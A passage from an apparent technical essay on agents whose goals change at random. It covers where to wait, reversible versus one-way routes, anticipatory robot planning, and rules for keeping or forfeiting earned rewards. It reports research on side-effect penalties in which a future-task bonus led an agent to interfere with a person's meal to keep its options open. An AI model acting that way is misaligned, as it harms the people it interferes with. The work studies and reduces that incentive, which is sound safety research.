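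Fedus and colleagues also tested their agent on 19 Atari games, where it improved on a strong standard agent in 14. A control agent that learned the same set of values but acted on ordinary exponential discounting did about as well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning values over many time horizons at once rather than from acting on a hyperbolic discount.

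## Why position matters after a switch, and when hovering pays

So far, we have assumed that every redraw returns the household robot to its charging dock. In a real home, the robot starts each new request from wherever it is, holding whatever it has picked up. The next-goal value $W$ then depends on the robot's state, so the rewards for position no longer cancel, and the agent should consider where it will be when its goal changes.

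The value equation tells us how much it should care on any single move. Suppose one action leads to a state $s_1$ that is better for the current goal, another leads to a state $s_2$ with a higher next-goal value, and neither brings an immediate reward. The second action is better when $(1-h)V_g(s_2) + hW(s_2)$ is larger than the same expression for $s_1$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{h}{1-h} > \frac{V_g(s_1)-V_g(s_2)}{W(s_2)-W(s_1)}.$$

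The left side is the odds of a redraw after this step. The right side is the loss to the current goal divided by the gain to the average new goal. At $h = 0.1$ the odds are 1 to 9, so the gain has to be more than nine times the loss, while at $h = 0.5$ it only has to be larger than the loss.

### What makes a position valuable

Suppose that completing a goal earns 1, and that the robot must walk $N$ steps before it can take the action that completes it. If no further redraw is coming, that goal is worth $\gamma^N$, which is also how Krakovna and colleagues value future tasks in a deterministic environment. $W$ is the average of these values over $D$, so it is higher when the robot is close, on average, to the likely goals. But being far from a goal lowers $W$ less than being unable to reach it. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a goal 20 steps away still has 36% of its full value, whereas a goal that the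 robot can no longer reach has none.

This is why irreversible moves can do so much harm. A robot can walk back after ten steps in the wrong direction, but if it goes through a door that locks behind it, it can no longer reach any goal on the side it left. An irreversible move may still be harmless, though, because a robot that can't restore its exact earlier state may still be able to serve every likely goal.

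Unspent resources also raise $W$. In the earlier choice between walking and running to a cup, running had a fixed energy penalty. Suppose instead that the robot has a battery with 10 units of energy, running uses 6, walking uses 3, and half of the likely goals need 5. A robot that runs has 4 units left, so if a redraw comes at the end of the run, it can't achieve half of the likely goals.

A robot can also do work ahead of time. Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, give the example of a robot that has to serve water at a desk. Filling a cup takes the least work. Washing a jar and filling that instead takes more work now but leaves less work for likely later tasks, such as cleaning the jar.

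The power measure of Turner and colleagues is similar to $W$, but it averages optimal values over goals that are not redrawn later. Like $W$, it tends to be higher where more options remain open.

### The best place to wait depends on the goals

In the five-tile hallway, a robot with two possible destinations does better to wait next to either room than halfway between them. $W$ is 0.901 on the tiles next to the two rooms and 0.891 on the middle tile. The robot's average walk to the two rooms is the same from all three tiles. But under exponential discounting, each further step of delay removes less value than the one before, so a short walk and a long walk are together worth slightly more than two medium ones.

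The centre becomes useful when there are more than two directions to go. Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, each leading to a room two steps away. The robot has no current goal, but one will soon appear in one of the rooms, each equally likely. If the robot waits at the junction, any goal is worth $0.95^2$, or 0.903. If it waits in a room, it has a one-third chance of already being in the right place and otherwise has to walk four steps, which gives an average of 0.876, so it should wait at the junction.

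Now let one room be more likely than the others. If the goal comes from that room with probability $p$, and every room is $d$ steps from the junction, waiting in the room is worth $p + (1-p)\gamma^{2d}$ and waiting at the junction is worth $\gamma^d$. The junction is better when

$$p < \frac{\gamma^d}{1+\gamma^d}.$$

For rooms two steps away, the threshold is 0.47. It is always below one half, so the junction is never better when there are only two equally likely rooms. With corridors 20 steps long, the threshold falls to 0.26, and the robot should wait in one of the three rooms even if all three are equally likely.

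Researchers in automated planning have studied such waiting places without discounting. *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues) defines a *centroid state* as one that minimizes the average distance to the possible goals, and a *minimum covering state* as one that minimizes the largest distance. *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States* (Karpas, 2022) explains that an agent would want either state when one of several goals will arrive later and there is time to prepare for it.

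The best place to wait depends on how much harm a delay does. If every step of delay is equally bad, the agent should go to the centroid. If a request expires unless the robot arrives within three steps, the robot can reach all three rooms in time from the junction, but from inside a room it can serve only that room. The junction is then best even if nine requests in ten come from one room.

Either kind of state can be hard to find, because a planner may have to compare a huge number of candidates. *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search* (Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo, 2024) reports algorithms that scale much better than earlier ones, which searched only forward.

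In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) use centroids against an opponent. In their example, the police are chasing a terrorist who may leave the city by bus, train or plane. An earlier method kept the patrol car still until the police had inferred the destination, when it could be too late to block the escape. The newer method sends the car west at once, which brings it closer on average to the possible destinations. Across several test domains, moving early increased the chance of stopping the opponent. The police have the same reason as an agent facing a redraw to choose a good position before they know what they will have to do, although the terrorist's goal is fixed and only hidden. Their method can also weight each goal, so that the waiting place is closer to likely goals.

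The best place to put an object also depends on $D$. In the simulated restaurant of *Courteous Anticipation*, a cleaning robot always has the same task, to clear a table with a dirty bowl on it, but the likely later tasks change with the other robots present. Working alone, the cleaner puts the dirty bowl on the nearest counter. If a cook robot shares the kitchen, the cleaner washes the bowl and puts it in a cabinet near the stove. If a server robot is there instead, the clean bowl goes on a cart near the server. With both present, it goes in the sink, which suits all three robots.

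### A short one-way route or a longer reversible one

An agent that already has a goal must weigh progress toward it against a good position. Suppose the robot wants a cup and can take two routes. The short route takes 2 steps but goes through a door that locks behind the robot, and $W$ is 0.2 everywhere along it. The long route takes 4 steps but lets the robot turn back at any point, and $W$ is 0.8 everywhere along it. At the end of either route, one more action picks up the cup, earns 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.95.

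A redraw can follow each of the $L$ steps of a route. The robot gets the cup under its present goal if none does, which contributes $(\gamma(1-h))^L$. The first redraw follows step $k$ with probability $h(1-h)^{k-1}$, and the robot then has $W$, discounted by $\gamma^k$. The value of the route is therefore

$$\big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^L + hW\sum_{k=1}^{L}\gamma^k(1-h)^{k-1}.$$

| Hazard per step | Short one-way route | Long reversible route | Better choice |
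|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.903 | 0.815 | Short |
| 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.795 | Short |
| 0.10 | 0.766 | 0.778 | Long |
| 0.20 | 0.644 | 0.756 | Long |

The two routes are equally good at a hazard of about 0.09. At $h = 0.10$, the current goal contributes 0.731 on the short route and 0.534 on the long one, so the robot should take the short route if only that goal counts. Position adds 0.035 on the short route and 0.244 on the long one, a difference just large enough to make the detour worthwhile. If the world reset at every redraw and $W$ were 0.8 on both routes, the short route would be clearly better, at 0.872 to 0.778.

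The result is sensitive to $W$. If the long route had a next-goal value of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the robot should take it only at hazards above about 0.30.

Fixing $W$ also ignores later goal changes, which make a dead end less damaging than it would be if the goal changed only once. Suppose the new goal is equally likely to be any of five, and behind the locked door the robot can serve only its present one. With a single change, $W$ is about 0.2 there. If the goal keeps changing, a robot that draws one of the other four goals can wait behind the door for a later redraw to bring back the one it can serve. At $h = 0.1$, this raises $W$ to about 0.4 and makes the short route worth 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the long route.

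### When waiting is a mistake

In all these examples, the reward comes when the robot completes a goal. Suppose instead that there are two stations, only one of which is active at a time, and the robot earns 1 for every step it works at the active one. Each redraw is equally likely to pick either station. A robot that hovers at the midpoint earns nothing, while one that stays at a single station earns 1/2 per step on average, because its station is active half the time.

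The midpoint is also no better as a position, because the average walk to the active station is the same from there as from either end. With three stations around a junction, the centre would be a better position, but the robot would still earn nothing while it waited there.

A third option is the switch-blind policy, which here means always walking to the active station. If the stations are $d$ steps apart, the long-run share of steps on which the robot earns a reward is

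$$\frac{1-h/2}{1+(d-1)h/2}.$$

The hazard appears as $h/2$ because half of the redraws return the same station. With stations four steps apart and $h = 0.1$, this is 0.83, well above the 0.5 from staying put. The two policies are equal at $h = 0.4$, and above that the robot loses so much time to walking that it should stay at one station and let the goal come and go. Hovering at the midpoint is the worst of the three at every hazard below 1, and at a hazard of 1 it is still the worst. (The judged-at-end rule would change this, because an agent that earns nothing along the way gives up nothing by waiting.)

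When completing a goal ends the episode, there is one more reason to wait, which is that the current goal may be a poor one. A robot that stands still until the next redraw can expect

$$\frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma(1-h)}\,W.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, $h = 0.1$ and $W = 0.8$, waiting is worth 0.52, so the robot should leave a goal worth 0.3 unfinished, even if it could complete that goal with its next action. If $h$ is 0.02 instead, waiting is worth only 0.22, and the robot should complete the goal.

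### Paying an agent to keep later tasks possible

In the value equation, the reward for position follows from the hazard, whereas Krakovna and colleagues chose to add a future-task bonus, $\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)V_i^*(s)$. With $\beta = 1$, their bonus would be close to the value equation's reward for an agent with a hazard of $1-\gamma$ and no separate discount for delay, except that the bonus looks only one task ahead. But they tried values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 1000 and kept the highest workable one, so their agent can give future tasks far more weight than the chance of a switch justifies.

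They also give the bonus at full weight, without the factor $1-\gamma$, in the state where the current task ends. So an agent that has reached its goal still gains from having left the vase intact, whereas in the two-route example nothing matters once the robot has the cup.

The future tasks are very simple. Each one asks the agent to bring about some state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be the target. If the only possible target were the starting state, the bonus would become a reward for reversibility, which other researchers had already used to prevent damage. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two in small grid worlds:

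- In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs into a vase.
- In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere from which it can still be moved.
- In the coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins, and the fastest way is to shove boxes against the walls.
- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The agent can go straight to its goal or make a detour to take the dish off the belt.

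The table gives the average number of harmful acts per episode for agents that calculated the bonus exactly. In Sushi the harmful act is taking the dish, and in the others it is unnecessary damage.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

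The reversibility reward kept the agent from breaking the vase but prevented no other damage. In Box and the coin worlds, the task itself makes it impossible to return to the starting state, so the agent loses the reward whatever it does and has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task agent does have a reason, because some future tasks involve moving those boxes.

The exact calculation ran out of memory in the world with three coins. A version that estimated the values with a neural network could handle that world but was less reliable. It averaged 1.04 damaging acts per episode there and 0.12 in Vase.

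In Sushi, the future-task bonus made the agent worse. The agent took the dish in every episode to keep later tasks possible, whereas it ignored the dish when it had no bonus.

Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this *interference incentive* arises in a world with two states. The world starts in $x_0$ and, if the agent does nothing, moves to $x_1$ and can never return. A future task may ask for either state. From $x_1$ the average value is $F(1)$, because only that task is still possible. From $x_0$ it is $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$, because the agent can satisfy one task immediately and the other a step later. The agent therefore gains by holding the world in $x_0$ whenever

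$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1).$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the incentive disappears only if $x_1$ is at least 20 times as likely to be the target as $x_0$. This is the same incentive that leads an agent to hover, but here the agent keeps its options open by preventing a change in the world that would otherwise happen.

Their remedy compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. If the agent is $n$ steps from a future goal and the reference agent is $n'$ steps from it, then in a world without chance the agent gets credit of

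$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}.$$

The reference agent lets the person eat the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. With this reference agent, the exact agent stopped interfering entirely in Sushi, and the neural-network version went from 0.64 to 0.05 acts of interference per episode. Krakovna and colleagues prove that following the baseline maximizes the bonus in deterministic worlds, but their proof doesn't cover worlds with randomness.

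It matters when the do-nothing baseline starts. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the baseline is "do nothing from now on", then once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline instead starts before the agent leaves the house, the vase stays intact by default, and the agent should close the door. Someone still has to decide what doing nothing means, which they leave as an open question.

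The baseline also has the side effect of removing the reward for hovering. If the reference agent is five steps from a goal and the agent has moved to within two steps of it, the formula still gives $\gamma^5$. The agent can lose credit for being in a worse position than the default, but it gains none for being in a better one. That makes sense for preventing damage, but such an agent would never wait at the junction or tidy a room for the sake of the next task.

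*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) objects that Krakovna and colleagues count only the agent's own future abilities. Its method rewards an agent for the returns that others can expect after the agent has finished. Such an agent would count the diner's loss if it took the sushi, provided the diner's enjoyment were among the returns it considered. The paper also offers a version that gives credit only up to the value of the starting state, which discourages harm without encouraging help. Another version counts only the worst case, much as the choice of a minimum covering state depends only on the furthest goal.

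Rewarding an agent for the state in which it finishes can also make it put off finishing if others can expect only losses afterward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent does finish if every step gives a negative reward, rewards are not discounted, and finishing is always possible.

### Preparing a home for the next task

Robotics researchers have measured how much a robot can save by leaving its surroundings in a good state. Dhakal and colleagues tested their anticipatory planner and also let the robot prepare by rearranging its surroundings before it had any task. Later work from the same group moved from blocks worlds to simulated homes and restaurants. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also included exact object positions, in a room where the robot may have to move obstacles to reach its target.

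The table gives the average cost per task. The units differ between settings, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated setting | No anticipation | Anticipation | Anticipation after preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks worlds | 827.8 | 785.1 (−5%) | 735.9 (−11%) |
| Homes | 260.1 | 246.1 (−5%) | 154.5 (−41%) |
| Restaurants | 1139.1 | 780.6 (−31%) | 654.7 (−43%) |
| Room with obstacles | 56.1 | 37.8 (−33%) | 9.5 (−83%) |

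Anticipation alone saved a lot in restaurants but little in homes. Talukder and colleagues explain that the home tasks only involved putting objects in places, so one task had little effect on the next. In the restaurants the robot also had to wash, serve and make coffee, and a dirty cup could delay several later tasks. The value of a good position depends on how much a task's possible end states differ in $W$, and in the homes they differed little.

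The savings from preparation don't account for the effort of preparing. In the blocks worlds, preparation saved an anticipating robot 49.2 per task, or 492 over a sequence of ten, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than about 60% of the effort of one ordinary task. In the homes, it saved 91.6 per task over sequences of twenty, so the robot could put as much effort into tidying up as seven ordinary tasks require and still break even. That effort may not matter if the robot has nothing else to do, but it should count if preparing keeps a user waiting.

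In the room with obstacles, preparation made anticipation unnecessary. The prepared objects tended to form a ring, so the robot could reach each one without moving another. Planning then had the same cost with and without anticipation, 9.5 per task, because the quickest way to do one task no longer put anything in the way of the next.

Preparation can also happen gradually. In the blocks worlds, a robot that anticipated later tasks but had no time to prepare beforehand needed less effort with each task. By the tenth, its effort was close to that of a robot that had prepared at the start.

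None of these experiments interrupts a task, so they don't test whether a robot should take a detour in case of an interruption. They show only that $W$ can differ a lot between ways of finishing a task. The planners also learned from the same kinds of tasks they later faced. Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in use may get tasks it has never seen, and its estimate of $W$ could then lead it to prepare for the wrong thing.

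*Courteous Anticipation* separates the benefit of anticipating one's own tasks from the benefit of anticipating everyone's. In the restaurant with three robots, tasks took 6.7% less time when each robot considered everyone's future tasks (courteous planning) than when it considered only its own (selfish planning), and 20.5% less than when it considered none. Much of the savings came from avoiding calls for help, as when the cook needs a clean pan and only the cleaner can wash one. When calls added no time, considering the other robots brought no benefit. When each call added 300 seconds, the average task took 352 seconds with courteous planning and 399 with selfish planning.

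They also gave the cleaner no tasks of its own and let it spend up to 100 seconds after every two tasks getting the restaurant ready for the cook and the server. The average time per task fell from 507 seconds to 263. Adding the cleaner's full allowance of 50 seconds per task brings the total to 313 seconds, still 38% below the original 507.

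## Whether rewards already earned are kept

In most of the examples so far, the robot gets one reward for completing a goal, and a later switch has nothing to take away. Many tasks instead give rewards along the way, or only at the end. An agent in such a task needs to know what a switch does to the rewards it has already earned.

A courier who earns a fee for each parcel works under the kept rule, because she keeps the morning's fees even if the dispatcher sends her to another district at noon. A software firm works under the forfeited rule if cancellation voids its contract, so that a client who cancels and orders something else owes nothing for the parts already finished. An analyst works under the judged-at-end rule if her client will grade the finished report against the final brief, regardless of which brief she had when she wrote each chapter.

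If an old goal comes back, rewards lost under the forfeited rule stay lost, just as a void contract stays void even if the client returns to the original order. Under the judged-at-end rule, earlier work can count again, as when a client returns to the first brief and the report written for it fits again. If a redraw gives the agent the goal it already has, no rewards are cancelled under any of the rules.

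### Why forfeiture removes the reason to hurry

In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a reward of 1 on the second step and a reward of 3 on the tenth. Suppose the episode lasts exactly ten steps, the world resets at every redraw, and $D$ contains so many goals that a redraw almost never returns the old one. The robot then expects the same rewards under later goals whichever plan it follows, so we can leave those rewards out of the comparison.

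If the robot keeps rewards it has already earned, the two rewards have the same expected values as before. If it forfeits them when the goal changes, a reward counts only if the goal also stays the same through every redraw after the robot collects it, including one that may follow the tenth step.

| Hazard per step | Kept: near | Kept: far | Forfeited: near | Forfeited: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
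| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

At a hazard of 0.2, the robot should take the near reward if it gets to keep rewards already earned when its goal changes. If it forfeits them, it should go for the far reward at every hazard below 1, because the far reward is always worth three times as much as the near one.

To see why, suppose the episode has $T$ steps and a reward $r$ is available on step $k$. The goal lasts long enough for the agent to collect the reward with probability $(1-h)^{k-1}$, and then lasts to the end with probability $(1-h)^{T-k+1}$. The expected reward is

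$$r\,(1-h)^{k-1}(1-h)^{T-k+1} = r\,(1-h)^{T},$$

and $k$ has dropped out. Under the kept rule only the factor $(1-h)^{k-1}$ applies, so each step of delay costs a factor of $1-h$, which is the extra discounting that makes an agent hurry. Under the forfeited rule, an agent that collects early is more likely to get the reward but must then hold on to it for longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. In a world that resets, the hazard lowers the value of every plan for the current goal by the same factor, so the switch-blind policy is optimal.

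This holds only if the reward stays at risk until a fixed date. If the client can cancel only until delivery, delivering makes the payment safe, so the firm has the usual reason to deliver sooner.

The best time to act also depends on whether a switch refunds the agent's costs, which it usually doesn't. Suppose a one-step job earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 0.4, with ten steps remaining and a hazard of 0.1 per step. Under the forfeited rule, a robot that does the job immediately keeps the reward with probability 0.35, so its expected loss is 0.05. If it waits until the last step and does the job only if the goal has survived, its expected reward is still 0.35, but it incurs the cost with probability 0.39 instead of 1, so its expected gain is 0.19. Under the kept rule, it would do the job immediately and gain 0.6. Forfeiture therefore removes the reason to collect rewards early, and unrecoverable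 costs add a reason to start late.

### Rewards that partly survive a switch

A cancelled contract may still pay for part of the finished work. Suppose each change of goal leaves the agent a fraction $\rho$ of what it has earned. Over one possible redraw, an earned reward keeps $1-h(1-\rho)$ of its value on average, so collecting a reward one step later multiplies its expected value by

$$\frac{1-h}{1-h(1-\rho)}.$$

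At $\rho = 1$ this is $1-h$, the kept rule, and at $\rho = 0$ it is 1, the forfeited rule. At $\rho = 0.5$ and a hazard of 0.1, it is 0.947, so the agent has about half as much reason to hurry as under the kept rule. In the near-or-far example, the robot should take the near reward above a hazard of 0.128 if it keeps everything, and above about 0.227 if it keeps half. (Retention depends on what the agent has earned, unlike compensation for the switch itself.)

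A power plant can also keep part of its income when a government changes its subsidies. Boomsma and Linnerud, in *Renewable energy investment under the risk of change in support schemes*, model a plant that receives a fixed tariff until the government replaces the tariff with a premium on top of the market price. The replacement comes at a constant rate $\lambda$. If the government honours existing contracts, an existing plant keeps its tariff for life. If the change is retroactive, the plant's value is

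$$r_0(\lambda)\,\bar K + r_1(\lambda)\,(S+\bar k),$$

where $\bar K$ is the old tariff, $S+\bar k$ is the revenue per unit under the new scheme, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the discounted years that the plant can expect to spend under each. For a plant that lasts 20 years, with a discount rate of 5% and a 10% yearly rate of change, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are both about 6.3. If the new scheme paid 60% as much as the old one, the plant would lose about 20% of its value.

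If the new scheme initially pays the same as the old one, and prices have no trend, the plant's expected value is the same whether or not the change is retroactive. Even then, Boomsma and Linnerud expect investors to postpone building, because future revenue would depend on market prices and an investor who waits can see how prices develop before committing money to a plant.

### How investors and players respond

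Subsidies are a close real-world comparison for the kept and forfeited rules. *Market and policy risk under different renewable electricity support schemes* (2015) finds, again in a model, that the prospect of losing a subsidy speeds up investment if existing plants would keep their support and slows investment if they would not. Both effects are what we would expect under the two rules for an investor who cannot recover the cost of building.

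An investor who hurries may also build less. In Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort's model (*Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*), a higher probability that the subsidy will be withdrawn makes a firm invest sooner but on a smaller scale.

Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, compared how actual investment changed from 2000 to 2017 in European Union countries with and without retroactive subsidy changes. A retroactive change reduced the investment rate by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind. This drop is consistent with the forfeited rule, but the study measures what investors did after a government had broken its promise. They may then have expected more changes, or expected to lose more in each one, and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

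In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) estimated the risk of expropriation in different countries from political conditions, such as the type of government and the amount of political violence. Comparing forests and oil fields offers a test of how this risk affects owners, because it should have opposite effects on the two. An owner can cut down a forest with little equipment and take the proceeds before anyone seizes the land, so a higher risk should lead to faster cutting. An oil field needs expensive exploration and machinery before it yields anything, and the owner can lose that investment too, so a higher risk should slow development.

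The data showed both patterns. Countries with a higher ownership risk lost more forest cover but explored for and extracted oil more slowly. Politically unstable countries differ from stable ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that ownership risk caused the differences. But general impatience would not explain why the same risk went with faster use of forests and slower use of oil.

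Experimenters can set the hazard directly in the laboratory. In Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 students each played 80 rounds in which a project's value moved randomly but tended to rise. They could invest at any moment and keep the difference between the value and a fixed cost, but the opportunity could also expire at any moment. The best strategy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin, which is smaller when the hazard is higher.

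In the condition where this margin was 18%, the students invested at almost exactly the right value on average. In the other three conditions, the best margins were 49%, 50% and 80%, but the students invested at about 32%, 34% and 61%. They therefore invested too early, although they came close to the best strategy in the last 20 rounds. They also responded too little to the hazard. Their average margins imply that the higher of the two hazards lowered the margin by 20 percentage points, whereas the best strategy would have lowered it by 31.

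The students in that game keep their earnings after a switch. In the experiments in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (Bach, 2015), players could lose theirs. They left a safe square to collect tokens while a computer-controlled predator slept, and if it woke and caught them, they lost all the tokens from that round. If we ignore later tokens and a trip has a probability $p$ of ending in capture, a player should go for another token only while holding fewer than $(1-p)/p$ tokens, which is four when $p = 0.2$. Players did go less often when they had more tokens to lose and when the predator was more likely to wake.

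But when they did go, they also set off later if they had more to lose. This was a mistake in the game, because the danger was constant and the token could disappear while they hesitated. The same thing happened when Bach replaced the predator with "static interference" that could corrupt the player's movement. He suggests that people bring expectations from natural environments, where danger often peaks when food appears and then subsides. Unlike under the forfeited rule, players could protect their tokens by staying in the safe square. The game therefore tests how people act when collecting more puts their earlier rewards at risk, but not whether they hurry when those rewards are at risk whatever they do.

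### One hub under three rules

So far we have let the world reset to isolate each rule's effect on hurrying. If the robot keeps its position instead, the rule also determines whether it should hover.

Suppose the robot stands at a hub with doors to four rooms, one for each goal. Entering a room takes one step, and the robot cannot leave again. Ten steps remain, the hazard is 0.1, and each redraw is equally likely to pick any of the four goals. There is no discounting. A matching room earns 1. To compare the rules fairly, let the environment check the room after any redraw in the relevant step. (In the value equation the reward comes before the redraw.)

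Under the judged-at-end rule, the check comes after the tenth step. A robot that enters the room for its current goal immediately must allow for ten possible redraws. With probability $0.9^{10}$ there is none, and the room matches. Otherwise the final goal is equally likely to be any of the four, so the room still matches a quarter of the time. The total is

$$0.9^{10} + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1-0.9^{10}\big) \approx 0.512.$$

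If the robot waits at the hub until the last step, only one possible redraw remains, and the robot succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925$.

Under both the kept rule and the forfeited rule, the environment checks the room in the step when the robot enters. If the goal later changes, the robot keeps the reward under the kept rule but loses it under the forfeited rule.

| Rule | Enter now | Enter on the last step |
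|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Forfeited | 0.459 | 0.925 |
| Judged at end | 0.512 | 0.925 |

Entering now is slightly worse when a goal change cancels earned rewards than when rewards are judged by the goal at the end, because a cancelled reward is not restored if the old goal returns.

Under the kept rule, the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting. It can enter only one room, so a redraw while it waits replaces its goal with another that is worth the same. Waiting was worse in the near-or-far example, where a robot that collected early could earn more under later goals. If the current goal were worth more than the others, or if waiting carried any penalty, the robot should enter immediately.

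The locked doors also matter. If the robot could leave a room in one step, entering early would do no harm under the judged-at-end rule, because the robot could still be back at the hub with one step remaining.

### How much the robot gains by waiting

Let there now be $n$ equally likely rooms, each $d$ steps from the hub, with no turning back once the robot sets off. If $m$ steps remain and the robot leaves immediately, the same reasoning as before gives a success probability of

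$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)(1-h)^m.$$

The latest it can leave is when $d$ steps remain, and $d$ then replaces $m$ in this expression. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from waiting under the judged-at-end rule:

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big[(1-h)^d-(1-h)^m\Big].$$

At $h = 0$ the gain is zero because the goal never changes. It is also zero at $h = 1$, where the environment redraws the goal after every step and the robot's choice of room makes no difference. The gain is largest in between, at

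$$h = 1-\Big(\frac{d}{m}\Big)^{1/(m-d)}.$$

For the hub with $d = 1$ and $m = 10$, this is a hazard of about 0.23, where waiting adds 0.52 to the probability of success. At a hazard of 0.5, waiting adds only 0.37, because the goal often changes as the robot enters, even if it has waited until the last step.

The robot has less to gain when the journey is longer. If the rooms were five steps away instead of one, the largest possible gain would be 0.19. If the journey took all ten steps, the robot would have no time to wait.

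If the goals are not equally likely, a robot that has to commit early should not always choose its current goal. Suppose a redraw picks one room with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and the current goal is one of the unlikely rooms. With ten steps remaining and a hazard of 0.1, the current goal's room will match the final goal with probability 0.41 and the likely room with probability 0.46, so the robot would do better to enter the likely room. Waiting until the last step to choose is still much better, with a probability of 0.94.

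### When waiting has a cost

In a variant of this example, the robot receives a penalty $c$ for every step it waits at the original hub. Waiting until the last step takes nine steps and raises the probability of success by 0.413, so it is worthwhile only if $c$ is below $0.413/9$, or about 0.046.

| Steps waited | Probability of success | Value at $c = 0.04$ | Value at $c = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
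| 0 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.609 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.493 | 0.443 |
| 7 | 0.797 | 0.517 | 0.447 |
| 9 | 0.925 | 0.565 | 0.475 |

At a cost of 0.04 the robot should wait until the last step, and at 0.05 it should enter immediately. At neither cost is an intermediate wait the best choice, and this is true at any constant cost per step. If there are $j$ possible redraws between entering now and the final check, waiting one more step raises the probability of success by

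$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)h(1-h)^{j-1}.$$

Waiting for one more step helps only if a redraw comes in that step and none comes later, because a later redraw would make the new information useless. Early in the episode there is plenty of time for another redraw, so the first step of waiting adds only 0.029, while the last adds 0.068. The early steps are worthwhile only because they let the robot reach the later ones, so it makes no sense to wait for a while and then give up.

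The right choice therefore also depends on how much time is left. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot should enter immediately when ten steps remain. But if it is still at the hub with five steps remaining, it should stay there until the last step.

Waiting to learn about something fixed has the opposite pattern. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent that must make an irreversible choice between a known reward and an unknown one, which it can estimate from noisy observations as it moves. They also find that delay is often optimal, especially when the options are hard to tell apart and waiting is cheap. But after $j$ observations with noise $\sigma$, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

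$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}}.$$

This is $0.28\sigma$ for the second observation and $0.04\sigma$ for the tenth. The unknown reward stays the same, so old observations remain useful and each new one adds less. Such an agent may sensibly wait for a few observations and then commit. In the hub, a redraw makes the old information worthless, so the most recent information is the most valuable.

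An agent may also be able to postpone only part of a decision. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, consider a shop with two suppliers. The cheaper one stops taking orders before a new demand forecast arrives, while the more expensive one takes orders before and after. They prove that if the expected value of the new information at least covers the cost of delay, the agent can settle the choices that are about to expire and leave the others for later.

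Exact calculations showed that, with a surcharge on late orders from the expensive supplier, it was better in some situations to order from that supplier early once the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 per unit. In this example the forecast changes while the goal stays the same, but the agent weighs information against delay much as it does at the hub.

### When the agent does not know when the end will come

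The robot can wait at the hub until the last step only because it knows which step is the last. Suppose instead that the episode ends with probability $e$ after each step, and that a robot still at the hub when it ends gets nothing. Let $A$ be the probability of success if the robot enters now. If it waits one step, it faces the same problem again with probability $1-e$, so waiting and then entering succeeds with probability $(1-e)A$. This is less than $A$ for any $e>0$, so the robot should enter immediately.

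With $e = 0.1$, the episode lasts ten steps on average. At a hazard of 0.1, entering immediately succeeds with probability 0.61, whereas an agent with a known deadline of ten steps could succeed with probability 0.925. The judged-at-end rule therefore favours hovering only if the agent has some idea of when the episode will end.

When the agent cannot foresee the end, the judged-at-end rule is similar to the kept rule. Step $t$ is the last one with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, so a reward that depends only on the last step has the same expected value as paying $e$ times that reward after every step. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2013), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, studied this in games that end at random, where the players' goal stays the same. In theory, players who care only about their expected earnings should play the same way whether they are paid for every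 round or only for the last one. In practice, according to an earlier version, *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games*, paying for every round appeared to work best at getting people to plan for the long term.

### Work that stays useful under the new goal

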